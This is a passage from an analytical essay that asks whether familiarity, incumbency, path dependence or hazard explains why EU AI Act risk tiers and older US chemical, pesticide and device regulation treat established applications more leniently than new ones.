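The best support for the familiarity explanation is a 2024 meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues on AI built for specific tasks, which should count for more than any single survey. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises its findings: familiarity and trust reduce perceived risk, while worries about privacy increase it. But *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, whereas people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Knowledge and use may therefore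 affect perceptions in different directions, and a study that counts both as familiarity could find that it raises perceived risk, lowers it or has no effect.

Kieslich and colleagues asked respondents to rate their own knowledge of AI from 1 to 5 and to report how often they used generative AI, from never to daily. Neither answer significantly predicted whether people thought that the benefits of legal AI outweighed its risks. For legal advice, the standardised coefficients were 0.10 for knowledge and 0.06 for use. For settlement, they were 0.01 and 0.10. Considering AI fair was more strongly associated with a favourable view (0.23 for legal advice and 0.26 for settlement).

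These results don't rule out an effect of familiarity. All four coefficients point towards greater acceptance, and the estimate for knowledge in the advice case is compatible with anything from no effect to about a quarter of a point per step on the knowledge scale. The regression holds perceived fairness constant, which excludes any effect that use has by making AI seem fair. Respondents gave a net judgement of benefits against risks, so the study can't show whether anyone saw less risk.

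A study by Li and colleagues may help explain why people can use a system and still know little about it. They showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot fails in one of 12 ways. Participants widely recognised failures that appear in the output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as developers' questionable collection of data. Using a system teaches people about the faults they can see, so years of experience with recommendations or email software could leave someone well informed about bad suggestions or lost messages but ignorant of what the provider does with the data.

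Experts may be the extreme case of familiarity with AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts, who each rated 15 of 71 short statements about the future of AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgements. The two groups largely agreed about medical diagnosis and criminal misuse but differed over AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions.

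Familiarity could explain this, but so could other things. People who already like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and experts may be right that some fears are exaggerated. Many of the statements also describe outcomes, such as AI creating many jobs, rather than applications that a law could put in a risk tier. If officials relied on such experts, their advice would probably have made the drafters more relaxed about AI in general, but it would not explain why they were more relaxed about old applications than about new ones.

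*AI risk perceptions and the effect of AI Act Safeguards*, an Austrian study by Kröll and colleagues, uses a survey of a representative sample to compare public opinion with the Act's treatment of particular applications. The University of Graz has published a summary by Stefan Thalmann, one of the researchers. EU law imposes strict safeguards on systems that detect fatigue in lorry drivers, but respondents cared most about road safety and found the safeguards excessive. Website chatbots count as low-risk, yet respondents worried about their data, manipulation and false information.

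Most people are surely more familiar with website chatbots than with fatigue detection, so this pair is evidence against the familiarity explanation. Benefits explain the difference better, because respondents could see what fatigue detection was for, while many customers feel that companies push chatbots on them. That matches Gregory and Mendelsohn's older finding that people already subtract some of the benefits when they rate risks. Thalmann also reports that people who are familiar with technology are better at assessing the risks of AI. This is a claim about accuracy, so such people will see less risk in some systems and more in others.

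Most of these studies compare people rather than the applications that a law has to rank, so even if they all agreed, they would be weak evidence that familiarity lowers an application's risk tier. Heavy users of AI could be calmer than everyone else about all 48 systems in the Lima survey and still rank them in the same order, in which case their familiarity would not help sort the systems into tiers.

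### People who have to apply the tiers

Once the law is in force, companies have to decide which tier their own systems belong to, and familiarity could again influence the decision. A provider might not check the high-risk list because its product seems too ordinary to be on it.

Classifying AI systems under the EU AI Act leaves room for judgement. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI sorted AI systems used in companies according to the draft Act. *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40% of them had no clear risk tier. That figure is out of date because lawmakers changed the high-risk list before adopting the Act. It also measures uncertainty about classification rather than bias towards a low or a high tier.

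In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how 78 employees of a large industrial company applied the Act's final text using a web tool that turned its rules into a series of questions. The researchers watched 11 of them classify real systems, including one that adjusts heating and ventilation in buildings and one that looks for fights in train camera footage. The other 67 worked alone while the tool logged what they did.

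People had trouble deciding whether their software was an "AI system" and what counted as a "safety component". They also struggled with the product-safety route, because they had to know whether any of 20 EU product laws requires an outside assessment. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the product-safety question.

Schnitzer and colleagues looked for the sources of difficulty and did not calculate how often people chose the wrong tier. When several participants reached the list of prohibited practices, they considered how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for, a mistake that probably leads to tiers that are too high. Difficulty with the definition of AI could have the opposite effect. An engineer who has used an optimisation program for 20 years may not think of it as AI, and so would never reach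 the question about tiers. The study does not report whether this happened.

### Which way the errors lean

Two publications from Delft University of Technology allow a rough count of how often people classified an AI system's risk too high or too low. Hanif and colleagues asked 16 people who worked with AI, seven of them with a legal background, to classify systems under the draft Act. Each person classified four systems using only the legal text and another four with a decision tree of up to 12 questions. Four of the eight systems were obvious cases with a known answer: a spam filter (minimal risk), a chatbot (limited risk), software that recognises patients' emotions (high risk) and remote biometric identification of political protesters (prohibited). The other four came from the literature on difficult cases.

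Accuracy on the obvious cases was 65.6% without the tree and 71.9% with it. Agreement between participants was poor, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When people used the tree, alpha rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on the difficult ones. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

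*Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023), the master's thesis behind this work, breaks the results down by tier. Without the tree, participants made 11 errors in 32 attempts at the obvious cases, and judging from the figures, at least eight of those errors placed the system in too high a tier. With the tree, they made nine errors, about half of them too high. No one wrongly placed a system in the minimal tier in either condition.

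The spam filter is the most ordinary system in the test. Hanif writes at one point that everyone classified it correctly, but the thesis's figures show that three of eight people placed it too high without the tree and two of eight with it. One lawyer first answered that the filter could do significant harm because of its possible effects on data protection, but eventually chose minimal risk. A system in the lowest tier can only be misplaced upwards, so these errors don't reveal a general tendency to overrate ordinary software. They do show that people who are asked to examine a familiar application don't always judge it harmless. The chatbot could have been misplaced in either direction, but all the errors were upwards, made by four of eight people without the tree and one of eight with it.

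The system people most often placed in too low a risk tier was emotion recognition for patients, which is not an everyday application. Nearly half of those who used the tree rated it as limited risk, reasoning that a system meant to help patients would not seriously violate their rights. The obvious benefit made the risk look smaller, as it did in the case of the Austrian lorry drivers.

Automatic speech transcription, one of the difficult cases, fits the familiarity explanation better. It is unsettled in the literature whether transcription is high-risk or minimal-risk. None of the participants who classified it with the tree thought it could do significant harm, and none chose a tier above limited risk. People hesitated between high-risk and prohibited for software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. But transcription is probably less dangerous than this software in most settings,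 which explains the difference just as well. Also, only eight people judged each system under each condition.

This evidence suggests that people do not favour low tiers when they classify AI systems that look ordinary. The evidence is weak, because it comes from a small test on a draft law and the participants in Delft had no money at stake. A provider does have money at stake, because putting its own product in the high-risk tier means paying for documentation, testing and oversight. If companies turn out to prefer low tiers for their established products, cost alone could explain that preference.

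## Institutional explanations for leniency towards established activities

An established activity can get lenient treatment even if nobody thinks it is safe. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, Huber (1983) observed that American law was much stricter on new hazards than on old ones, and doubted that the psychology of risk was the main reason. He put more weight on how much politicians stand to lose by acting against something that people already make, sell and use.

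### Standards for old risks, screening for new ones

Huber distinguishes standard setting, under which a firm operates until an agency orders it to do something more safely, from screening, under which a firm needs permission before it can start. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, sets standards, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens new drugs and food additives. Congress generally chose standards for old risks, such as cars and coal smoke, and screening for new ones, such as nuclear plants and new pesticides. The same division exists within single agencies. The FDA has to approve new additives, but not substances "generally recognized as safe", a group that dates from the late 1950s, when the agency polled scientists about substances already in use.

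Regulatory procedure determines whether the regulator must show that something is risky or the company must show that it is safe. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against OSHA's limit on workers' exposure to benzene because the agency had not met its burden of showing that the limit would reduce a significant risk. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse to approve a new additive simply because it doesn't know whether the additive is safe. Many products are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and this difference in burden keeps existing ones on the market while excluding new ones.

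Under screening, the applicant pays for research into a product's risks, but under standard setting the agency pays. A pesticide maker might have to spend $20 million on tests to get a licence. If it expects to earn only $19 million from the pesticide, it will not apply, even if the pesticide is safe. Delay also favours established products. A firm waiting for a licence earns nothing from its product while the patent runs down, whereas a firm waiting for a new standard saves the cost of complying with it, and skilled litigation may prolong the delay indefinitely.

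Laws on old risks usually limit what a rule may cost the industry. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a standard for cotton dust that, by OSHA's estimate, would still leave 15% of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease. A stricter standard would have cost the industry too much to count as "feasible". Huber found that screening laws rarely contain such limits.

The AI Act also divides the burden of proof, but by whether a use is listed as high-risk rather than whether it is new. The provider of a listed system has to justify leaving the high-risk tier, whereas the Commission has to act before an unlisted system can enter it. A new application will therefore probably start outside the tier.

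Huber supports the pattern with examples rather than a count, and some of the examples fit badly. Aircraft are among the screened risks, although airlines had been carrying passengers for more than half a century by 1983. Drug companies were also old and powerful, yet each new drug needed FDA approval. If age brings protection, it seems to protect existing products more than the firms that make them.

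### Political cost or public fear?

One explanation for the double standard is that legislators screen new hazards because they know less about them. Huber replies that people in the field lack good information even about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. Another, psychological explanation is that legislators react more strongly to rare catastrophes than to common causes of death. Huber is sceptical of this too, because old technologies cause rare catastrophes just as much as new ones do.

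That reply counts only against dread as the explanation, since dread is largely about catastrophe. It doesn't rule out newness, which participants in the psychometric studies judged mostly separately from deadliness. Legislators could be wary of a technology because it is unfamiliar to them, without imagining any particular disaster.

Huber attributes this leniency to Congress's belief that keeping a new risk out is cheaper than reducing an old one. Cleaning up an old hazard takes cash, the industry fights back, and consumers resent losing products they are used to. Blocking a new product only forgoes an opportunity, and that loss is hard to see. The industry can avoid the field, and the consumers who would have benefited don't know what they have missed. Huber gives the example of drugs that the United States licensed years after other countries did. The delay harmed patients who went without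 the drugs, but legislators care more about political consequences than economic ones.

Familiarity is part of why consumers resent losing a product, but the familiarity explanation requires it to lower their perception of the risk. People can defend something because they would miss it while still knowing that it is dangerous, as many smokers do.

Huber also describes a feedback loop in which legislators regulate a product strictly out of vague anxiety, the public infers from the strictness that the product is especially dangerous, and support for even stricter rules grows. So even if surveys had found a close match between the AI Act's tiers and public perceptions, the law might have shaped those perceptions. Ruling that out would require surveys from before the law.

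Marchant (2008), in *Lessons for New Technologies*, accepts Huber's pattern but attributes it partly to the "exotic, unfamiliar nature" of new technologies, sensational reporting and activist campaigns. The paper, which advocates against special rules for new technologies, gives the example of Magic Nano, a bathroom cleaner launched by a German company. Within days of the launch, dozens of customers complained of injuries from inhaling it, and some organisations called for an immediate moratorium on all nanotechnology products. Interest in the case vanished when the German government announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology.

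The cleaner, the injuries and the firms with something to lose were the same before and after the announcement, so neither hazard nor incumbency can easily explain the change in alarm. This is good evidence that an unfamiliar technique attracts extra alarm. However, the announcement did change what people could infer from the injuries about other products. If nanotechnology had caused them, hundreds of products already on sale might have been dangerous too, so some of the alarm may have been reasonable. The alarm also died down before anyone wrote it into law.

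### When old industries want strict rules

Huber found regional politics somewhat more convincing than psychology. The economist Robert Crandall had already proposed this explanation, and a year later, in *An Acid Test for Congress?* (1984), he argued that members of Congress from the Midwest and Northeast used the Clean Air Act to protect their old industries from the growing South and West. Votes for strict environmental controls came mostly from the richer, slow-growing states of the Midwest and Northeast. The strictest controls applied to new plants, which firms were more likely to build in the South and West. Many old power stations in the Midwest emitted four or five times as much sulphur dioxide as the law allowed a new plant of the same size.

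In 1977 Congress went further and required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gases, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated a year later that this would raise electricity rates by as much as 11% in the Southwest but by only 0.3% in the industrial Midwest. Producers of high-sulphur coal benefited, because Midwestern utilities no longer had a reason to buy low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmentalists also supported the requirement. Yet a 1979 study found that making it stricter would increase total emissions, because utilities would keep their old boilers longer.

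Familiarity does not easily explain why new coal plants are treated more harshly than old ones. Both use a familiar technology and emit a familiar pollutant, so someone who judged hazards by familiarity would have little reason to treat them differently. Regional interests explain the difference much better. Crandall's account also implies that established AI firms may support strict rules if the rules fall mainly on newcomers, so an industry that welcomes regulation is not necessarily weak.

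### How old categories get into new laws

Existing rules can also shape a new law without much lobbying. Historical institutionalism, a school of political science, studies how earlier choices about rules and organisations limit later ones. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) uses "path dependence" narrowly, for processes in which each step in one direction makes another in that direction more likely.

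Pierson illustrates this with an urn that contains one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Red and black are equally likely on the first draw. If it is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises to 2/3, and after three reds in a row it is 4/5. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw changes the proportion of red by less than 0.1 percentage points. The proportion eventually settles at a level that depends heavily on the chance results of the first few draws.

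Four things can make an early choice reinforce itself: high set-up costs, learning through practice, the benefits of doing what others do, and people's expectations about which option will win. All four apply to product-safety law. Testing bodies are expensive to establish, and their inspectors improve with experience. Manufacturers and their customers come to rely on the same certificates, and firms invest in a system they expect to last. A legislature that wants to regulate AI therefore has good reasons to use product-safety law as its template.

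If institutional history shaped an AI law, some of its risk tiers would depend on older procedures, such as the outside assessments behind the AI Act's product-safety route. Two equally hazardous systems could therefore end up in different tiers because of how lawmakers treated the underlying products long before anyone put AI in them. The low-hazard explanation could still account for some of these differences, since the earlier lawmakers presumably required outside assessment where they saw more danger.

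Path dependence preserves strict rules as well as lenient ones. Unlike familiarity, it can therefore explain why AI in long-regulated sectors such as medical devices is placed in high-risk tiers.

Some in this school doubt that early choices lock in so firmly. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* cites research suggesting that lock-in is rare, and argues that institutions last only while people keep mobilising support for them. Small changes can then add up to large ones. Streeck and Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) classifies several kinds of gradual change, of which layering, drift and conversion matter most for AI law. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog post on European welfare states, briefly defines each.

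Layering means adding new rules to an existing institution without replacing it, as France did in the 1980s when it introduced social assistance alongside its established social security system. In an AI law, layering would leave sector regulators in charge and add AI duties to the rules they already enforce. The products in Section B of Annex I are close to an extreme case, because the AI law adds very little and leaves them mostly to their own sector's law. If layering explains the leniency towards established activities, how strictly the law treats an AI system should depend on how strict its sector's regulator already was, not on how long people have used the application.

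Drift occurs when rules stay the same while circumstances change, until the rules no longer serve their purpose. For example, a legislature thinking of filters that use simple word lists might leave spam filters unregulated, and the same leniency would later cover filters built on language models. This requires no decision, so it leaves no written record. Researchers would have to look for applications whose technology has changed a great deal but whose risk tier has not. The yearly review of the AI Act's high-risk list should make this easier, because leaving the list unchanged despite new evidence of harm is then a decision.

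Conversion puts an existing institution to a new use. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, describes a far-reaching example in German vocational training. In 1897 an authoritarian government reformed the training system to support independent artisans, whom it saw as a defence against a revolutionary working class. By the late twentieth century the same system had become central to cooperation between employers and unions. The most important changes had happened outside wars and revolutions.

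In an AI law, conversion would produce a list of uses that follows existing legal categories. Profiling, for example, was a concept in EU data protection law before it became the reason some systems can never leave the high-risk tier. The list would cover in detail the activities that older statutes already name, such as hiring and lending, but it would have gaps where a harm has no established legal name, whether the application is old or new.

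None of these mechanisms requires drafters to think that an old application is safe, but Pierson's account overlaps with the familiarity explanation at one point. Pierson argues that because politics is so complex, people fit new information into their existing "mental maps" and tend to filter out whatever contradicts them. An official who helps write the rules and has always thought of email software as office equipment might therefore overlook evidence that it does harm.

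### Does the law really go easy on the old?

In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, Gillette and Krier (1990) dispute Huber's view that courts treat public risks too harshly and should defer more to expert agencies. Public risks, such as nuclear power or mass-produced vaccines, come from central or mass production, reach many people, and are largely beyond the understanding and control of those exposed. Private risks include driving and heating a house with a wood stove. Gillette and Krier argue that courts may handle public risks better than the courts' critics suppose, and that agencies would fall well short of expectations if courts deferred to them.

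Public risks may get too little control because lawsuits work badly when a harm is spread thinly over many people, comes from many sources or takes decades to appear. Victims may not know who hurt them, or may have lost too little to sue. These problems depend on how a harm is distributed, not on how new it is. A platform's recommender system is a public risk in this sense and also one of the more familiar uses of AI. If such a system is in a low risk tier, thinly spread harm could explain this just as well as familiarity does.

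Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) argues that American agencies often fail to regulate new risks at all. Before an agency can issue a rule, it must answer public comments, estimate the rule's costs and benefits, and be ready to defend its reasoning in court. It can rarely do this for a technology whose effects are still unknown, so it waits. Meanwhile, start-ups grow, form trade associations and hire lobbyists. By the time the agency has its evidence, the industry may be strong enough to block the rule. Wansley's main examples are fracking and e-cigarettes, with self-driving cars as a more tentative third.

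This is compatible with Huber's pattern, though it appears to be the reverse. Lack of knowledge can lead an agency that issues licences to stop a new product, but it prevents an agency that has to write a rule from acting. The treatment of a new technology therefore depends on whether premarket checks covered it before it arrived. The AI Act requires such checks for listed uses and certain products, and lets everything else onto the market without them. On this view, the minimal-risk category should contain some very new applications as well as many old ones.

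### A familiar application with no industry behind it

Wansley also distinguishes two ways a technology becomes hard to regulate. In interest group entrenchment, firms organise and resist. In social norm entrenchment, the public would oppose new restrictions even if no firm lobbied against them. If mobile phones had been found to cause cancer in 1990, when only about five million Americans subscribed to a mobile service, restricting them would probably have been possible (the US National Institutes of Health had found no evidence that they do). Once almost everyone had a phone, it would have been much harder, partly because people tend to assume that something legal and widespread must be harmless.

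Familiarity does not always reassure people. Wansley describes a 2009 experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues on nanotechnology. Among people who learned almost nothing about it, views of its risks did not depend on cultural outlook. Among those who read two paragraphs about its risks and benefits, 86% of people with a hierarchical and individualist outlook thought the benefits were greater, compared with 23% of those with an egalitarian or communitarian one. The result suggests that becoming familiar with a technology can divide people, although reading two paragraphs gives them far less familiarity than years of use.

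A low risk tier for an old application is usually consistent with either kind of entrenchment, and the drafting record may not show which one explains it. Pierson notes that where power is most unequal, the stronger side often doesn't have to use it openly. Officials who expect a fight with an industry may leave its product off a list without any lobbyist having to write to them.

A better test is a familiar application with no organised industry behind it. If incumbency protects old applications, this one should be as likely to face strict rules as a new application with the same hazard, but if perceived familiarity protects them, it should still be placed in a low risk tier. Household wells are a rough example from outside AI. Gillette and Krier report the claim that public water supplies are usually safer than private wells, yet US federal drinking-water standards do not cover household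 wells, even though their owners are not a powerful industry. But well owners mostly put themselves and their families at risk, and inspecting every well would be expensive, so familiarity is only one possible reason for the leniency.

In AI, the nearest equivalent might be a scoring formula that a school or small charity builds for itself to rank applicants. No vendor would defend it, but associations of schools or charities might, so a researcher would have to check that they had stayed out of the debate. It would also help to study the opposite case, an unfamiliar application that a well-organised industry wants to sell. If incumbency explains leniency, regulators should place that application in a low risk tier, whereas if perceived familiarity does, they should place it in a high one.

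Even a low tier for the homemade formula would not be enough to support the familiarity explanation without evidence of what people thought about the formula's risks. For example, mobile phone users might oppose restrictions because they believe phones are safe, or because they can't imagine living without them. Only the first reason would support the familiarity explanation.

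## Statistical tests of regulators' decisions in older fields

Huber argued from examples that American law is harder on new hazards than on old ones. Anyone can choose examples to fit a theory, so some researchers have tested regulators' decisions statistically. They measure how dangerous each of a large number of substances is, then check whether some other trait also helps predict which ones the regulator acted on. Much of this work concerns chemicals that cause cancer, because laboratories can measure how potent they are.

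### A model of which substances get regulated

The usual tool is a probit regression, which estimates how each trait changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A simple version for chemicals is

P(regulated) = Φ(*a* + *b* × synthetic + *c* × potency).

"Synthetic" is 1 for a man-made chemical and 0 for one that occurs in nature. Potency is commonly measured by the daily dose that causes cancerous tumours in half of the laboratory animals given it, and a lower dose means a more potent chemical. The function Φ turns the total in the brackets into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%, and −1 gives 16%.

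If regulators respond only to hazard, *c* will be positive and *b* will be zero. A positive *b* means regulators are more likely to regulate a synthetic chemical than a natural one of the same potency.

The economist Kip Viscusi found something close to the second pattern. *Carcinogen Regulation* (Viscusi, 1995) reports that regulators' decisions are driven by whether a chemical is synthetic or natural, and that the severity of the risk plays a very small role. *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, 2006) gives figures for 267 synthetic and 98 natural chemicals from a database of carcinogenic potency. The FDA regulated 47% of the synthetic chemicals and 34% of the natural ones, although nearly the same share of each group caused cancer (50% and 48%). Viscusi adds that the synthetic chemicals were less carcinogenic, presumably meaning less potent.

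Without the potency term, these percentages correspond to *a* = −0.41 and *b* = 0.34. The gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the sample has only 98 natural chemicals, so the gap's 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 24 points, and the effect could be anything from trivial to large.

Toxicology gives little reason for the gap. *Nature's chemicals and synthetic chemicals* (1990) reports that between 30% and 50% of natural chemicals, and the same range of synthetic ones, test positive for cancer and other kinds of damage at high doses. The National Research Council's *Synthetic Carcinogens in the Diet* (1996) takes it as given that a chemical has the same toxic properties whether it comes from a plant or a factory, but leaves open whether natural chemicals as a class differ from synthetic ones.

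### Does "synthetic" mean unfamiliar?

Viscusi attributes the bias to ambiguity aversion, people's tendency to avoid risks whose probability they don't know precisely, even when the best estimate is no higher than for a risk they know precisely. Citizens pressure governments into policies that reflect this aversion. This explanation resembles the familiarity one, except that the cause is uncertainty about a risk rather than inexperience with it.

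But being synthetic is a poor measure of being unfamiliar. Saccharin is synthetic and has been on sale since the nineteenth century. Mustard and coffee are familiar foods, but they contain natural carcinogens that few people have heard of. Sjöberg's finding that people object to interfering with nature would also predict stricter treatment of synthetic chemicals, however old they are. Adding the year each chemical first came into use would help separate the effect of being unfamiliar from the effect of being synthetic.

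The law may explain part of the result. Under the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. An agency that applies this rule literally must ignore potency. In practice the FDA was less rigid. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) found 11 decisions on indirect carcinogenic additives between 1980 and 1985, and the FDA did not require anyone to reduce the existing risk in any of them.

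Another possibility is that regulators act where there is somebody to regulate. A synthetic additive has a manufacturer, who can often use a substitute. To remove a natural carcinogen from coffee, the FDA might have to restrict coffee. In that case, *b* measures the cost of acting and would shrink if the model included that cost.

### When hazard does predict regulation

Travis and colleagues did consider cost, and their results give much more support to the low-hazard explanation. They reviewed 132 federal decisions on carcinogens whose risks had been estimated beforehand. Where few people were exposed, agencies always acted if the most exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer was above about four in 1,000, and never acted if it was below one in 10,000. For risks to the whole US population, the two thresholds fell to about three in 10,000 and one in a million. Between the two thresholds,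 agencies regulated a substance if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved.

These findings can be reconciled with Viscusi's because the samples differ. Viscusi started from a database of chemicals, many of which the FDA had never regulated. Travis and colleagues started from regulatory decisions, so every substance in their sample had already reached an agency and received a risk estimate. Synthetic origin may influence which substances an agency examines, while hazard and cost influence what it then does about them. If lawmakers behave similarly, familiarity would matter most when they decide which uses of AI to consider for a list, and least when they debate the uses already under consideration.

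The two studies also measure danger differently. One used potency, a measure of hazard that ignores exposure, whereas Travis and colleagues used risk estimates that include it. A potent chemical that nobody encounters needs no rule, so a weak link between potency and regulation does not by itself show that regulators neglected danger.

*The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992), the most detailed study of this kind, examined whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled the registrations of 19 cancer-causing pesticides between 1975 and 1989. Each pesticide was registered separately for each crop, which gave 245 decisions, 96 of them cancellations. The probit model included the cancer risks to consumers and to the workers who mixed or applied the pesticide, how much growers would lose from a ban, and whether interest groups had commented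 on the proposed decision.

All three kinds of variable affected the EPA's decisions. Where the EPA had an estimate, the average lifetime cancer risk to workers who applied the pesticide was 1.2% for cancelled uses and 0.015% for the others. An extra $1 million in growers' losses reduced the probability of cancellation by between 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Comments from environmental groups made cancellation more likely, and comments from growers made it less likely. The last result supports the incumbency explanation, although growers also commented more often when their potential losses were larger, so their comments are partly a proxy for the pesticide's real benefits.

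The EPA's decisions implied a value of about $35 million for each cancer case avoided among workers who applied pesticides, but only $60,000 among consumers. Cropper and colleagues suggest that the agency cared more about the workers because each faced a much larger risk and was easier to identify. A regulator's decisions can therefore depend strongly on the hazard to one group and hardly at all on the hazard to another.

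The 245 decisions contain less information than their number suggests, because the EPA cancelled either every use or none for 14 of the 19 pesticides, and a single fungicide, captan, accounts for 44 of the 96 cancellations. A later dissertation, *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, covers 2,722 uses and also finds that dietary health risks influenced the EPA. Both studies cover only pesticides already on the market, so neither can show whether the EPA would have treated a new one more strictly.

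### Old and new chemicals in US law

Some laws classify things directly by age instead of using a stand-in such as "synthetic". The largest example is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which treats industrial chemicals already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979 differently from later ones. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. For an existing chemical, the EPA had to find evidence of possible risk or of substantial production and exposure before it could order tests.

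The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. According to its report *Chemical Regulation* (2005), about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce in 1979. The EPA had since required tests on fewer than 200 of them and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Over the same period, companies submitted 32,000 new chemicals, and the EPA's reviews led to some action on more than 3,500, or 11%.

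Most of the 3,500 actions were mild, so the gap is weaker evidence of a bias against new chemicals than it first appears. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after hearing that the EPA planned controls. The EPA issued orders on over 1,200 chemicals, for example to protect workers or to require tests once production reached a certain level, and companies had to give notice of any significant new use of about 570. The EPA imposed immediate rules against an unreasonable risk on only four of the 32,000 new chemicals, which is roughly one in 10,000, as is the figure of five in 62,000 for existing chemicals. The big difference was in the cheap measures that work best before a product is on sale. The comparison also leaves out the restrictions that other laws on air, water and workplaces placed on some existing chemicals.

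Many chemicals had been used for years without producing the evidence of safety that might have justified lighter treatment. In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. Only 7% had results for all six basic measures of toxicity and behaviour in the environment, and 43% had none. The EPA knew little about new chemicals either, since only about 15% of companies' notices about them included results from health or safety tests. It mostly predicted the new chemicals' effects from those of chemicals with a similar structure.

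Asbestos shows that an old substance can stay in use even when no one believes it is safe. In 1989 the EPA issued a rule to phase out most uses of this known carcinogen. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1991 because it lacked "substantial evidence", GAO told Congress in 2009. At that time, five existing chemicals were still the total under restriction. The burden of proof explains this outcome much better than familiarity does. Familiarity could still have influenced the legislators who set that burden in 1976, but their reasons can't be inferred from the counts of chemicals.

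Congress amended the law in 2016. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) gives as one reason the long-standing concern that the EPA lacked the authority to obtain information and to regulate chemicals that present unreasonable risks. The amended law sets deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, which GAO now tracks alongside the review times for new ones. By 2016, regulators had treated old chemicals leniently for forty years, which fits path dependence at least as well as it fits perceived familiarity.

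### Devices that resemble older devices

Under US law, a manufacturer can usually bring a moderate-risk medical device to market by showing the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The manufacturer does not have to prove safety from the beginning. The FDA may have cleared the predicate in the same way, and the chain of predicates can lead back to a device that was on sale before the system began in 1976.

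Small differences can add up along such a chain. If each device kept 90% of its predecessor's design, the tenth successor would keep only about 35% of the original (0.9 to the power of 10), even though each device closely matched the one before it.

A device can also stay in a lenient category for a long time before anyone examines it. Viscusi gives the example of silicone breast implants, which escaped serious safety scrutiny until a series of successful lawsuits led the FDA to suspend their use. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but the law itself treats a new device more leniently if it resembles an old one. Officials can follow this procedure by comparing designs, whether or not they feel that the device is familiar or safe.

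### What a random sample of risks shows

The results of all these studies depend on which cases the researchers chose. For example, earlier writers comparing Europe and the United States drew broad conclusions about which was more cautious from prominent subjects, such as genetically modified food. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this selection problem by drawing cases at random.

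The researchers collected every list of risks they could find in the research literature, merged the duplicates into 2,878 distinct risks, and drew a sample of 100. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe regulated it more strictly, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. Two researchers scored every risk separately, then agreed on a value and weighted it by their confidence in it.

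The average weighted score was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but by 2004 its lead was still below 0.1. Individual risks varied much more:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
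| Shift towards Europe being stricter | 21 |
| Shift towards the United States being stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks for which the researchers found no information. Even so, someone could choose from 32 cases to argue that Europe is more cautious, or from 23 to argue the opposite. Spam filters and applicant ranking are only two examples, chosen for their striking contrast, and they deserve the same suspicion as cases picked to support either argument.

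The study also poses a small problem for the familiarity explanation. The United States was clearly stricter than Europe on the three sampled risks from alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. Drinking and smoking are about equally familiar in both places, so familiarity can hardly explain the difference.

Hammitt and colleagues compared laws as written, not how they were enforced, and gave large and small risks the same weight. More importantly here, their list of risks came mostly from research on risk perception, so it leaves out harms that nobody had thought worth asking about.

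### Why AI is harder to test

Most of the chemical studies concern agencies that made many decisions under a fixed law. Legislators negotiated the entries on the AI Act's high-risk list together, so the entries are even less independent of one another than the EPA's decisions on captan.

The lack of a common scale is a bigger problem. Animal tests are an imperfect guide to human cancer, but they let researchers rank hundreds of chemicals by the same measure. Nobody has an equivalent for AI applications, whose harms include injury, deception and the loss of a job. The harm also depends on who uses a system and on whom, so a single score per application would hide much of the variation. Researchers who compare harm records with risk tiers have to use much rougher measures.

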